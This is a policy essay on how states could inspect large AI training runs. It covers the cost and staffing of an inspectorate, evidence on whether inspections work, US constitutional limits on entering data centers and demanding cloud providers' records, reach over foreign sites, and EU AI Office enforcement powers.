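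Meat inspectors are much more numerous. In the early 2020s, the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service had about 8,000 staff for some 6,800 plants. Its budget was about $1.2 billion a year, or $150,000 per staff member. Taxpayers pay for normal shifts and the plants pay for overtime. Inspectors examine animals before slaughter and each carcass afterward. They also have more direct power, because a plant that sells meat across state lines may not slaughter unless an inspector is there. An inspector who accepts a gift meant to influence the work can be fired and imprisoned for at least a year.

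When a business can't operate without an inspector, it wants the government to employ enough of them. In 2013, automatic budget cuts threatened to send meat inspectors home without pay for several days, which would have closed plants across the country. The industry protested, and within weeks Congress moved $55 million to keep the inspectors at work. AI developers could have the same interest if a rule forbade them to start a very large training run until inspectors had checked the site. If runs could proceed without inspection, developers would have no reason to complain about a shortage of inspectors.

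Such a rule would also make delays expensive. If 38,000 chips had to wait a week for an inspector, the idle computing would be worth about $32 million at $5 per chip-hour, and the authority would come under pressure to approve runs quickly. A government shutdown could stop all new runs. BIS says the 43-day shutdown in late 2025 slowed its review of export licenses, and an inspectorate that depended on yearly appropriations could face similar delays. Fees paid by the data centers would partly protect it if Congress let it spend them during a shutdown.

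### A cost model

The simplest estimate assumes 100 sites, four inspectors based at each, and $400,000 a year per inspector:

100 × 4 × $400,000 = $160 million

The inspectors would cost 0.02% of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026, an investment total reported by Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

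The $400,000 has to cover salary, benefits, offices, travel and management. Existing budgets suggest it is about right. The Institute for Progress calculates about $350,000 for a technical employee at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. The BIS enforcement unit's $122 million is equivalent to $408,000 per position, and the NRC's hourly charge is equivalent to slightly more.

Four inspectors per site is a weaker assumption, because the right number depends on what the authority wants them to do. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,750, so keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes five people. Four would be enough to cover ordinary working hours and some evenings and weekends. The table compares a four-person team with other arrangements at the same cost per person. In the first row, visiting teams would spend one week at the site and one week analyzing records,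 and each inspector would work 44 weeks a year.

| Arrangement | Inspectors | Cost per year | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of four visit each of 100 sites four times a year | 73 | $29 million | 0.004% |
| Four inspectors based at each of 100 sites | 400 | $160 million | 0.02% |
| Two inspectors on duty at all hours at each of 100 sites | 1,000 | $400 million | 0.06% |
| Four inspectors based at each of 1,000 sites | 4,000 | $1.6 billion | 0.2% |

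Besides the 500 inspectors, a state would need ten teams of ten to examine developers' offices and records, which would add $40 million. It would also need technical staff. BIS has about one engineer or other technical specialist for every five criminal investigators, to work out what a product can do and testify about it. At that ratio, 500 inspectors would need 100 specialists, adding another $40 million.

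The strongest test of a developer's records is to repeat part of its work, which takes computing power. A run of 10^26 operations uses about 82 million H100-hours, so repeating 1% of it takes 820,000. At $2 to $5 per hour, that costs $1.6 million to $4.1 million. Repeating 1% of 20 such runs a year would cost $33 million to $82 million. In total, the inspectorate would cost about $270 million to $320 million a year, or about 0.04% of the four companies' planned investment.

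Owners of large data centers could easily pay for this through fees. Four inspectors cost $1.6 million, while 38,000 H100s rented out all year at $2 per hour bring in about $670 million. For an owner with 759 H100s and at most $13 million in revenue, the same fee would be 12% of that revenue. To cover such small sites, an authority would need to visit them at random or fund the inspections with a levy on large sites.

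### Why money may not be the limit

The people who understand large training runs best can earn far more in other jobs than as inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and says senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The paper gives no source for either range. If the figures are roughly right, even the best-paid inspector would earn about a quarter of what the lowest-paid of these engineers earns. Arms control agencies have had an easier time recruiting because specialists in fields such as nerve agents have few private employers to choose from.

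An American inspector could earn more than that. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, and the Institute for Progress wants CAISI to use special authorities that allow higher pay for senior scientists, up to about $226,000 in 2025. Some US financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, have their own pay scales, and Congress could create one for an AI inspectorate.

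Paying market salaries would not add much to the total cost, because most of the work, such as checking serial numbers, seals and cables, requires careful technicians rather than frontier AI engineers. Suppose 150 of the 600 staff in the larger model needed experience of training large AI models, and the authority paid each of them $1 million instead of $195,200. That would add about $121 million a year, and the whole inspectorate would still cost less than 0.1% of the four companies' investment. A legislature might not accept paying an inspector $1 million, though, when the president's salary is $400,000.

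Finding enough specialists would be harder than paying them. OpenAI credited 287 of its people in its paper on GPT-4, so 150 specialists would be about half the size of that team. The authority would compete for them with every major developer, and higher salaries cannot quickly increase the number of people who have trained a model at this scale.

Some experts do take the pay cut. CAISI employs Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that CAISI's technical staff are widely regarded as among the best in Washington. The British institute found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that the companies then listed in their documentation. These examples suggest that a state could staff a specialist team of a few dozen. It is less clear whether an authority could recruit hundreds, or whether people who enjoy AI safety research would want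 to check logs at a data center in Indiana.

Secondments could bring in people who wouldn't take a permanent government job. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the House science committee in July 2026 that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* already advertises guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary jobs. A US law also lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits, but the Institute for Progress considers such loans a stopgap. The law doesn't cover ordinary companies, so a developer could not lend its engineers this way. That excludes some expertise, but it also prevents engineers on loan from inspecting their employer's rivals.

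Short tours also require a lot of hiring. With 400 posts and two-year tours, the authority would need 200 new inspectors every year, and if each needed six months of training, a quarter of every tour would pass before the inspector was fully useful. With seven-year stays, it would need 57 a year. The chemical weapons inspectorate limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think it has already lost expertise as a result. The NRC's seven-year limit does less damage because it applies only to time at one plant, so inspectors can move to another plant and stay with the agency.

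An inspector who expects to join a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. The authority could bar inspectors from working for any company they had inspected until, say, two years after they leave. Because there are so few large developers, this would rule out many of the best jobs and make recruitment harder still, so the authority might have to pay people during the waiting period. If 100 inspectors left each year and each received half of a $200,000 salary for two years, the payments would come to $20 million a year, which the fees could cover.

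Hiring contractors is the quickest way to add staff, and they might do well at counting chips. But a contracting firm is another intermediary, and it would have a conflict of interest if it also worked for AI companies. The authority would need enough experts of its own to recheck the firm's work, and its own officials would have to make any decision to stop a run.

CAISI's recent history suggests that good staff also need some protection from politics. According to Transformer, the White House removed the center's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to White House officials. A White House official said this was a response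 to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November the center had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An engineer considering a temporary government job might reasonably worry more about whether anyone would be allowed to act on an unwelcome finding than about the salary.

### Do official inspections change what companies do?

Government inspections made workplaces safer in California. The state's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. The study found no loss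 of jobs or sales.

More frequent inspections had much less effect in Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues reported a trial at 960 industrial plants, separate from their earlier experiment with private auditors. The state's pollution board inspected a random half of the plants about twice as often as the rest. The plants inspected more often were slightly more likely to obey the rules, but their average pollution did not measurably fall.

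The difference arose partly because the extra visits went mostly to plants that were clean or only moderately over the limit, and the board rarely punished moderate violations, as the auditor experiment also showed. The board normally sent its inspectors where it suspected the worst pollution. It visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ten times. The researchers, however, required it to assign the extra visits at random. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the board targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

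California's agency also chose workplaces at random, but only within industries with high injury rates, where an inspector was likely to find something to correct. Many safety hazards are cheap to fix, for example by putting a guard on a machine, whereas a factory may need expensive equipment to clean its waste water. The Californian study largely compared being inspected with not being inspected. In Gujarat, most plants already expected some visits, and the trial measured the effect of additional ones.

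A secret training run is more like the extreme polluter than the unguarded machine, because few sites would have one and most random visits would find nothing. An authority with good leads should send many of its inspectors to sites where power use, chip deliveries or a provider's records look wrong. Duflo and colleagues found that the pollution board's targeting helped even though its information was poor, and the BIS specialists with their spreadsheets probably had a similar problem. Better data could help an inspectorate more than another hundred inspectors would.

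Random visits would still be worth keeping for some sites. A developer that knew which signals attracted inspectors could try to avoid producing them, but it couldn't avoid a random draw. Unlike a textile plant slightly over a pollution limit, a developer caught hiding a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have committed a serious breach, so the visit could lead to a large penalty. But if developers expected the leniency that Gujarat's plants received, they would have little reason to fear random or targeted inspections.

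## What may a state legally demand from a provider or an inspected firm?

In the United States, an official generally needs the owner's consent or a warrant to enter a private data center, but can often get a customer's billing records from a cloud provider without a warrant. Both rules come from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. An agency also needs a statute that gives it the power to inspect or to demand records. Critics of BIS say it lacks such a statute for rented compute.

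### Entering the building

The main case on inspecting businesses is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In 1975, a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Its manager, Bill Barlow, turned the inspector away because he had no warrant. Congress had authorized these inspections without a warrant, but the Court held, five to three, that this violated the Fourth Amendment.

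The Court softened the decision's effect on inspectors by making these warrants easy to get. An inspector can get one by showing that the agency chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, whereas police looking for evidence of a crime must show good reason to think they will find it. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the business, so inspectors can still arrive unannounced. The Court also expected most businesses to let inspectors in without a warrant.

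A plan to inspect a random 30% of large data centers each year should easily qualify, because random selection is neutral. Even if an authority visited 100 sites four times a year and every owner refused every time, it would need only 400 warrants. For targeted visits, it could set criteria in advance, such as inspecting every site whose power use exceeds its declaration by more than 20%, or it could show the judge specific evidence of a breach.

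A warrant also limits what inspectors may examine. The Court rejected the agency's claim that its inspectors could review a broad range of company records without a warrant. A warrant to count chips would therefore not let inspectors read a developer's training code. A warrant for one visit would also be a doubtful basis for stationing inspectors at a site for months, so the authority would probably need a statute or license that allowed this.

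Employees may report what they see at work, and the Court confirmed that the government may use what they report. The whistleblower rewards described earlier should therefore be permissible under this case, unless officials tell an employee to search for something.

### The exception for closely regulated industries

Inspectors don't need a warrant in some industries that the government already supervises closely. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). In 1982, five plainclothes police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard where Joseph Burger took cars apart and sold the parts. They asked for his license and his record of the cars he had bought, both of which state law required, but he had neither. The officers copied identification numbers, found that some of the cars and parts were stolen, and arrested him.

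The Court upheld the inspection by six votes to three, reasoning that the owner of a closely regulated business can expect less privacy. It set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- The rules would not work properly if inspectors needed warrants.
- The statute does the job of a warrant: it tells owners to expect inspections, and it limits their time, place and scope.

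The dissent objected that if junkyards were closely regulated, ["few businesses will escape such a finding"]([S16]).

The Court later took a narrower view of the exception. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four. SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* explains that the rule failed because hotels had no opportunity for "pre-compliance review", meaning a chance to have someone neutral consider their objections before they faced punishment for refusing.

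This review can be quick and simple. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) compares it to a subpoena, an order to hand over records that the recipient can ask a judge to cancel. An agency can issue one without evidence of a crime. The Court added that if police suspected a hotel would tamper with its register, they could guard it until a judge decided. For computer logs, an authority might seal a copy immediately and leave it unread until the judge ruled.

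The Court also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated. It said it had placed only four industries in that category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels differed because they did not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015). In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required for most government inspection*, Little reads the decision as restricting the exception for closely regulated industries.

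### Are AI data centers closely regulated?

AI data centers in the United States have few of the features that made New York's junkyards closely regulated.

| Feature | New York junkyards in 1987 | US data centers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License | Every business that took cars apart needed one | No general license for AI computing |
| Records for inspectors | A list of vehicles and major parts | No general duty to record AI training for inspectors |
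| History of oversight | About 140 years for junk shops | Recent |
| Rules elsewhere | Many states allowed inspections without a warrant | New state rules, some of them about electricity |
| Warning of inspections | In the statute | None for AI computing |

Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes national security regulation of data centers as growing but fragmented. US states are adding rules too. Texas, for example, now requires data centers and other large electricity users to be able to reduce their demand in a grid emergency, according to WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026). Such rules give data center owners no reason to expect officials to check what their chips are computing.

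Congress could change this with a licensing law. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner proposed new rules for frontier models and data centers in July 2026. The best precedent for applying the exception to AI is a passage from a 1981 mining case, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Burger*. The justices wrote that it would be absurd if inspectors always needed a warrant in a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power merely because its regulation was recent.

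A license alone might not be enough, though. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit considered a Kansas law that required a licensed dog kennel to admit inspectors within 30 minutes. The court sent the case back for further examination of whether the business was closely regulated at all. The Animal Legal & Historical Center lists the factors the court considered, including the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules are, and whether other jurisdictions have similar ones.

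A law that covered only sites with more than, say, 10,000 advanced chips, required detailed records and set out when inspectors could come would be more likely to qualify for the exception to the warrant requirement than one that covered every data center. But judges might still see a data center as an office full of computers, most of which do harmless work. An authority should therefore plan to get warrants, which would take little effort, rather than rely on the exception. A state agency may have to get them anyway, because a state's constitution can rule out the exception, as New York's highest court held in 1992.

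### Records that a provider holds

A customer has weaker protection for information it has given to another company. The Supreme Court developed this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, partly in cases about banks. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements to keep records and report large domestic cash transactions. It did not decide whether customers could object to those reports, because the customers who sued had not shown that they had made any transactions large enough to report.

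Two years later, the Supreme Court answered much of that question in *United States v. Miller*. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had subpoenaed a suspect's checks and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had no protected privacy interest in them, because they were the banks' business records and he had voluntarily given the banks the information.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records from a phone company without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that they needed one, because the records revealed so much about his life and his phone had produced them without any real choice on his part. The Court left in place the older rule that investigators can obtain ordinary business records without a warrant.

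Billing data for rented chips are much closer to bank records than to records of a person's movements. Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025) argues for strong privacy limits on compute rules but accepts that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect records of compute purchased and used. An authority could therefore order both providers in the running example to report how many chips the developer rented and for how long. It would still need a suitable statute, because the federal Stored Communications Act restricts what cloud providers may tell the government about their customers.

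The legal limits on demanding power records depend on who takes the reading. A utility's monthly meter records for a data center are ordinary business records. An inspector who enters the building to clamp a probe onto a cable is conducting a search and needs a warrant or consent. A provider's own second-by-second readings for each machine fall between these two cases. A customer might argue, citing *Carpenter*, that such detailed readings reveal the customer's activities. This argument seems weaker for a company training a model than for a person going about daily life, but it would become stronger as classifiers improved at extracting information from the readings.

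Officials have more freedom to observe a data center from outside. The Court held in 2001 that pointing a heat sensor at a house was a search, but mainly because the home has special protection. In 1986, it allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. Satellite images of cooling equipment should be at least as acceptable.

Customer content, such as code, training data and models, has the strongest protection. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that people could expect privacy in their emails even though their internet provider had reserved a right to look at them. Lu expects similar protection for encrypted content in the cloud. An authority that wants a developer's code may do better to subpoena the developer directly, although the developer then learns about the investigation. The developer can challenge a demand that is too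 broad or irrelevant, but a company, unlike a person, cannot refuse on the ground that its documents would incriminate it.

### When a provider searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment limits the government, so a company can look through its customers' files for its own reasons and tell the police what it finds. But if it searches mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as the government's agent and apply the same limits. Lu explains that the Supreme Court has provided no clear test, and appeals courts use different ones. Some consider whether the company meant to help officials or pursue its own ends, and others also consider whether the government compelled the search.

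In a 2020 case, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it compared customers' files with known images of child sexual abuse. Federal law required Google to report any such images it found, but didn't require it to look for them. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's proposed 2024 rule would not have made cloud providers government agents either, since they would have had to report only the training runs they knew about.

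A provider has little reason to investigate its most valuable customers, so an authority may have to order it to do so. If the order covered customers' code, however, the provider would probably become the state's agent, and its search would need a warrant just as an official's would. The authority would then gain no legal advantage by going through the provider.

An order to add up chip-hours does not have this problem, because a provider's status as a state agent matters only if it conducts a search, and reading its own bills probably isn't one. Banks compile their cash reports only because the law requires it, and the Court still upheld that duty. The law is less clear on a compulsory workload classifier, because the provider would be analyzing technical records it already has, but only on the state's orders.

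Officials could also exceed their legal authority after a classifier raises an alarm. Appeals courts disagree about whether police may open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. One court that allowed it relied on the accuracy of Google's matching system. A classifier that is right in only one alarm out of 16, as in the earlier example, would be a weak justification for opening a developer's code without a warrant, though the alarm could help officials apply for one.

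### Encryption and compelled speech

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, so that the provider cannot read it. Lu compares this to locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as a sign that the owner reasonably expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued instead that encrypting a message is more like translating it into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Lu and other scholars reply that nobody can work out a modern key from general knowledge, so encryption keeps people out much as a lock does.

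Courts also disagree about whether customers give up their privacy by accepting a provider's terms of service. Ordinary users rarely read those terms, so their consent is doubtful, but a developer that rents 38,000 chips has lawyers who negotiate the contract. If that contract plainly allowed the provider to report the developer's usage to the authority, the developer could hardly claim that it didn't know.

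Lu's other argument concerns the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually let the government require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. The number of chips a customer rented should meet this test, but a provider's opinion on whether a customer's model could help hackers might not. The proposed 2024 rule could have required such opinions.

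Honest providers can disagree about how many operations a customer used. A compute rule could therefore be easier to defend legally if it required providers to report chip types, quantities and hours, which are plain facts, and had the authority calculate the operations from them.

Lu goes further and argues that the government cannot force a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption. Some courts have treated code as speech, and providers publicly promise not to build such backdoors, so forcing them to build one would make them contradict their own message. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

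This is the weaker half of Lu's case. The decisions she cites on encryption code mostly concern academics who wanted to publish it, whereas a tool for unlocking a server is functional and communicates little. Banks also promise their customers confidentiality, yet the law requires them to report some transactions. Lu does have a good practical objection to a general backdoor. It would expose every customer to catch a few, and a determined developer could get around it by adding its own encryption.

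None of this is a serious obstacle to the scheme Heim and colleagues proposed, which avoids customers' code and data. Lu recommends limiting compute rules to usage and transaction records. Her objections would apply if an authority wanted to know what a model could do, or required providers to install monitoring software on machines that customers control. She acknowledges that the records easiest to collect lawfully are not always those that reveal the most about risk.

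### Data centers in other countries

A state's inspectors cannot enter a data center in another country without that country's permission, because each state controls official acts on its own territory. But international law lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. Suppose the developer in the running example rents half its chips from an American company's data center in Malaysia. American inspectors would need Malaysia's consent to visit, but if a statute allowed it, the US government could order the company to hand over its billing records or stop the run.

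Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far such orders could reach. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. Using investment as a stand-in for computing power, and an outside estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States, they calculated the share within American reach:

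0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76, or 76%

The true figure could be higher or lower. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, and some of those operators may be American. But China publishes little about its data centers, so the sample probably includes too few of them. The data also end in 2024 and include projects that companies had announced but not built. The estimate is good evidence that American companies run a large part of the world's compute, but not that the share is close to 76%.

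The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires an American provider that receives a valid warrant or other order to produce data it controls, wherever it keeps them. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to give investigators emails stored in Ireland. The Act would not by itself let a compute authority demand regular reports or stop a training run, because it relies on existing procedures, which are used mainly in criminal cases. Congress would have to write a similar provision into a compute law.

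The Fourth Amendment may give foreign customers little protection against such orders. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. The more important limits would come from the host country's laws and its willingness to enforce them.

Host countries object that a foreign government should not control computers on their soil through the company that runs them. Richardson and colleagues note that India and the European Commission promote domestic data centers as a way to protect national or European interests, a goal that an American operator could partly defeat. EU law generally does not recognize a foreign order for personal data unless an international agreement supports it. Personal data would include the names of a customer's employees but usually not a company's chip-hours. The EU's Data Act covers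 other data and requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing it where this would conflict with European law.

A provider could therefore receive an American order to disclose records and a local order to keep them secret, and would have to break one. The CLOUD Act allows agreements between governments to avoid such conflicts, and the United States has made them with Britain and Australia. Richardson and colleagues expect that orders about compute would need similar negotiations. Without them, each order would give other countries another reason to choose operators that the United States cannot command. China has comparable powers over its own companies, so a country that replaced an American operator with a Chinese one would only change which foreign government could give the orders.

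## Should a central authority work through national bodies or send its own agents?

If a central authority can reach developers only through national bodies, a government can block enforcement by not looking. Suppose an international organization adopts the rule in the running example, and the developer and both of its cloud providers are in one member country. The national regulator could demand the providers' records and add up the compute they show. But the government wants its developer to stay ahead of foreign rivals, so the regulator never asks. It then truthfully tells the organization that nobody in that country has reported a run above 10^26 operations.

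### Hamilton's argument

Americans argued about a similar problem in 1787. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress could ask the thirteen states for soldiers and money but could not raise either from citizens directly. In *The Federalist 15*, Alexander Hamilton complained that Congress's decisions bound the states in theory but were "mere recommendations" in practice. Each state government would judge a measure by its own interests, often without knowing why the country needed it.

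If each of the thirteen states independently had a 90% chance of carrying out a measure, the chance that all of them would was 0.9^13, or about 25%. Hamilton expected worse, because a state that saw its neighbors contributing less than their share would ask why it should contribute more. A compute rule needs fewer governments, since most of the chips are in a few countries. With four governments, the same calculation gives 66%, but the government that fails to cooperate may be the one with the leading developer.

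In *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton argued that when a federal measure depends on state governments, they can defeat it by choosing "not to act or to act evasively", and citizens may never notice. If federal officials carry out the measure themselves, a state has to obstruct them openly, which is riskier for its leaders. Hamilton also saw that the central government would struggle to tell whether a state was unwilling or unable to comply. Likewise, a national AI regulator that reports no breaches may be protecting a developer, or it may have nobody who understands training records.

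Hamilton concluded that the union needed authority over individuals, with courts to enforce it. He was campaigning for the new Constitution, and he exaggerated when he claimed that a state could be coerced only by force. A central authority that controls a government's funding can also punish it by withholding money. In October 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for disobeying an order about its judges, and when Poland didn't pay, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. But a regulator that quietly fails to investigate leaves much less evidence than Poland did by breaking the rules in public.

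A treaty organization usually has neither the EU's courts nor its budget. Hamilton accepted that independent nations could make treaties for precise purposes, with the details fixed in advance, but he expected them to keep those treaties only while it suited them.

### The case for national bodies

National officials already know the local law, language and companies. They can get a warrant from a local judge, ask the grid operator for power records and call the police if a company refuses entry. A central authority's own inspectors would still need help with all of this. Citizens can also vote out a government whose inspectors abuse their power, while they have little influence over an international organization.

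Using existing regulators may save money, but it could waste scarce expertise. If each of the EU's 27 members needed ten people who understood large training runs, the EU would need 270. A central team of 50 could serve every country, because few have a site large enough to matter.

The United States limits how far its federal government can use state officials. The Brady Act of 1993 required local sheriffs and police chiefs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs sued, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the federal government cannot compel states to administer a federal regulatory program. The majority reasoned that the states had kept their sovereignty under the Constitution. It also objected that Congress could otherwise use the police of all 50 states at no cost to itself, and that the president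 would lose control over how officials carried out federal law.

Congress therefore could not order Texas officials to inspect data centers for a federal compute rule. It could pay states that agreed to help, or send federal inspectors. The ruling does not stop the federal government from regulating data centers directly.

Justice Breyer argued in dissent that using local officials can protect local independence better than creating a new federal bureaucracy. He pointed out that Switzerland, Germany and the EU have their members carry out many central laws, partly for this reason. His examples show that Hamilton's remedy is not the only workable one. But those systems have courts that can rule against a member, and their members share many other interests. A treaty between rival AI powers might lack both advantages.

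### How the AI Act divides the work

For most of the AI Act, the EU follows the pattern Breyer described. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning products that use AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. But the Commission alone, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, including those above the 10^25 threshold.

The Office has been able to use its main powers over these models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as escalating steps. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if there are signs of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to correct a problem or, in the most serious cases, withdraw the model from the market.

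Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets the same 3% limit for withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for those breaches.

If the developer in the running example were subject to this law, the Office could order it to produce its training records and its contracts with both cloud providers. But orders under Article 91 go to the developer, so the Office could not use them to get the bills directly from the providers. If the developer concealed one of the contracts, it would risk a fine, but the Office would need another source to discover the omission.

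Before August 2026, the Office could deal with developers only informally. Its main work was preparation, including a voluntary code of practice that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed but Meta did not. Christoph suggests that the Office begin by asking every signatory to show how it is keeping its promises. For compute, the Office could ask for the records behind each reported total before it suspects that any total is false.

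The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines will take time. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the largest platforms' duties taking effect in August 2023, but did not fine it €120 million until December 2025. An AI developer could train several models in that time. The Commission can act faster when it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence suggests a breach. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can then temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

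### What moved to the center in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave the AI Office more products to supervise. The Office is now the sole supervisor of an AI system when the same corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. A model developer's own chatbot would normally qualify, but a bank's chatbot built on another company's model would not. The Office also took over supervision of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Digital Policy Alert dates these responsibilities from 2 August 2026.

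The European Union justifies the transfer in the law's recitals by citing the reach of these systems and the need for coherent supervision. Without the transfer, the Office might examine a model while a national regulator separately examined the chatbot built on it. National authorities keep some areas where they have specialist knowledge or special responsibilities. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, these include certain regulated products and AI used by financial institutions, police and courts.

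Centralization also makes national authorities depend on the Office. If a national authority suspects a system under the Office's control, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The national authority cannot simply take the case itself. The Office could therefore fail to act for a member, which is the reverse of Hamilton's worry that members would fail to act for the center.

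### Can the AI Office enter a data center?

For general-purpose models, the Office can get extensive access to the model, but the law does not expressly let it enter premises. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through software interfaces, other technical means and source code. The implementing regulation adds the model's weights (its parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have and require the developer to turn off logging that would reveal what the Commission's testers were doing.

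The machines that host a finished model may not be the ones that trained it, so officials would still need training records to estimate how much compute the training used.

The Omnibus gives the Office a right of entry, but only for the AI systems it supervises. Officials can enter a company's business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during the inspection. If the company resists, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. If national law requires a judge's approval, the judge can check whether the planned force is excessive but cannot reconsider whether the inspection is needed.

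This is close to Hamilton's design because the center chooses the target and sends its own agents, while local courts and police help them get through the door. If national police refused to come, that would be visible. The Office can also fine a company that refuses an inspection up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day it refuses. For a company with annual revenue of €100 billion, that is at most about €13.7 million a day.

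These powers would help little with the running example. They cover only premises in the EU that belong to the company under inspection, so the Office could not use them to inspect a training site in Texas, or one in Finland that belonged to a cloud provider renting chips to the developer. The Office might find training records at the developer's Dublin premises while inspecting its chatbot. The law lets it use what it finds for any purpose of the AI Act, so those records might support a case about the model. But the developer would probably go to court if the chatbot inspection looked like a pretext.

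To enforce a compute rule by direct inspection, the EU would need to extend the right of entry to training records and cloud providers' data centers. It would also need the host country's consent to inspect sites outside the EU.

### Where national enforcement of EU law fell short

Data protection shows what might have happened if the EU had left general-purpose models to national bodies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office leads most cross-border cases against it. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all chose Ireland for that office, so its Data Protection Commission became the lead regulator for much of the industry. Ireland also depends on a few American companies for a large part of its corporate tax revenue.

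Other regulators thought the Irish regulator was too slow and too lenient. In its draft decision against WhatsApp, it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Regulators elsewhere objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, told it to reconsider. The final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In a case about Meta's transfers of data to the United States, the Irish regulator proposed no fine. The Board required one, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion.

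These cases don't prove that Ireland was protecting the companies. Its regulator had to investigate some of the world's richest companies with the resources of a small country, and it has imposed most of the largest fines under the law. But the Board could correct a lenient draft decision only after the Irish regulator had investigated and written one, and it would have had much more trouble correcting a failure to investigate. Christoph, too, considers central enforcement of the AI Act an advantage over uneven enforcement by 27 data protection authorities.

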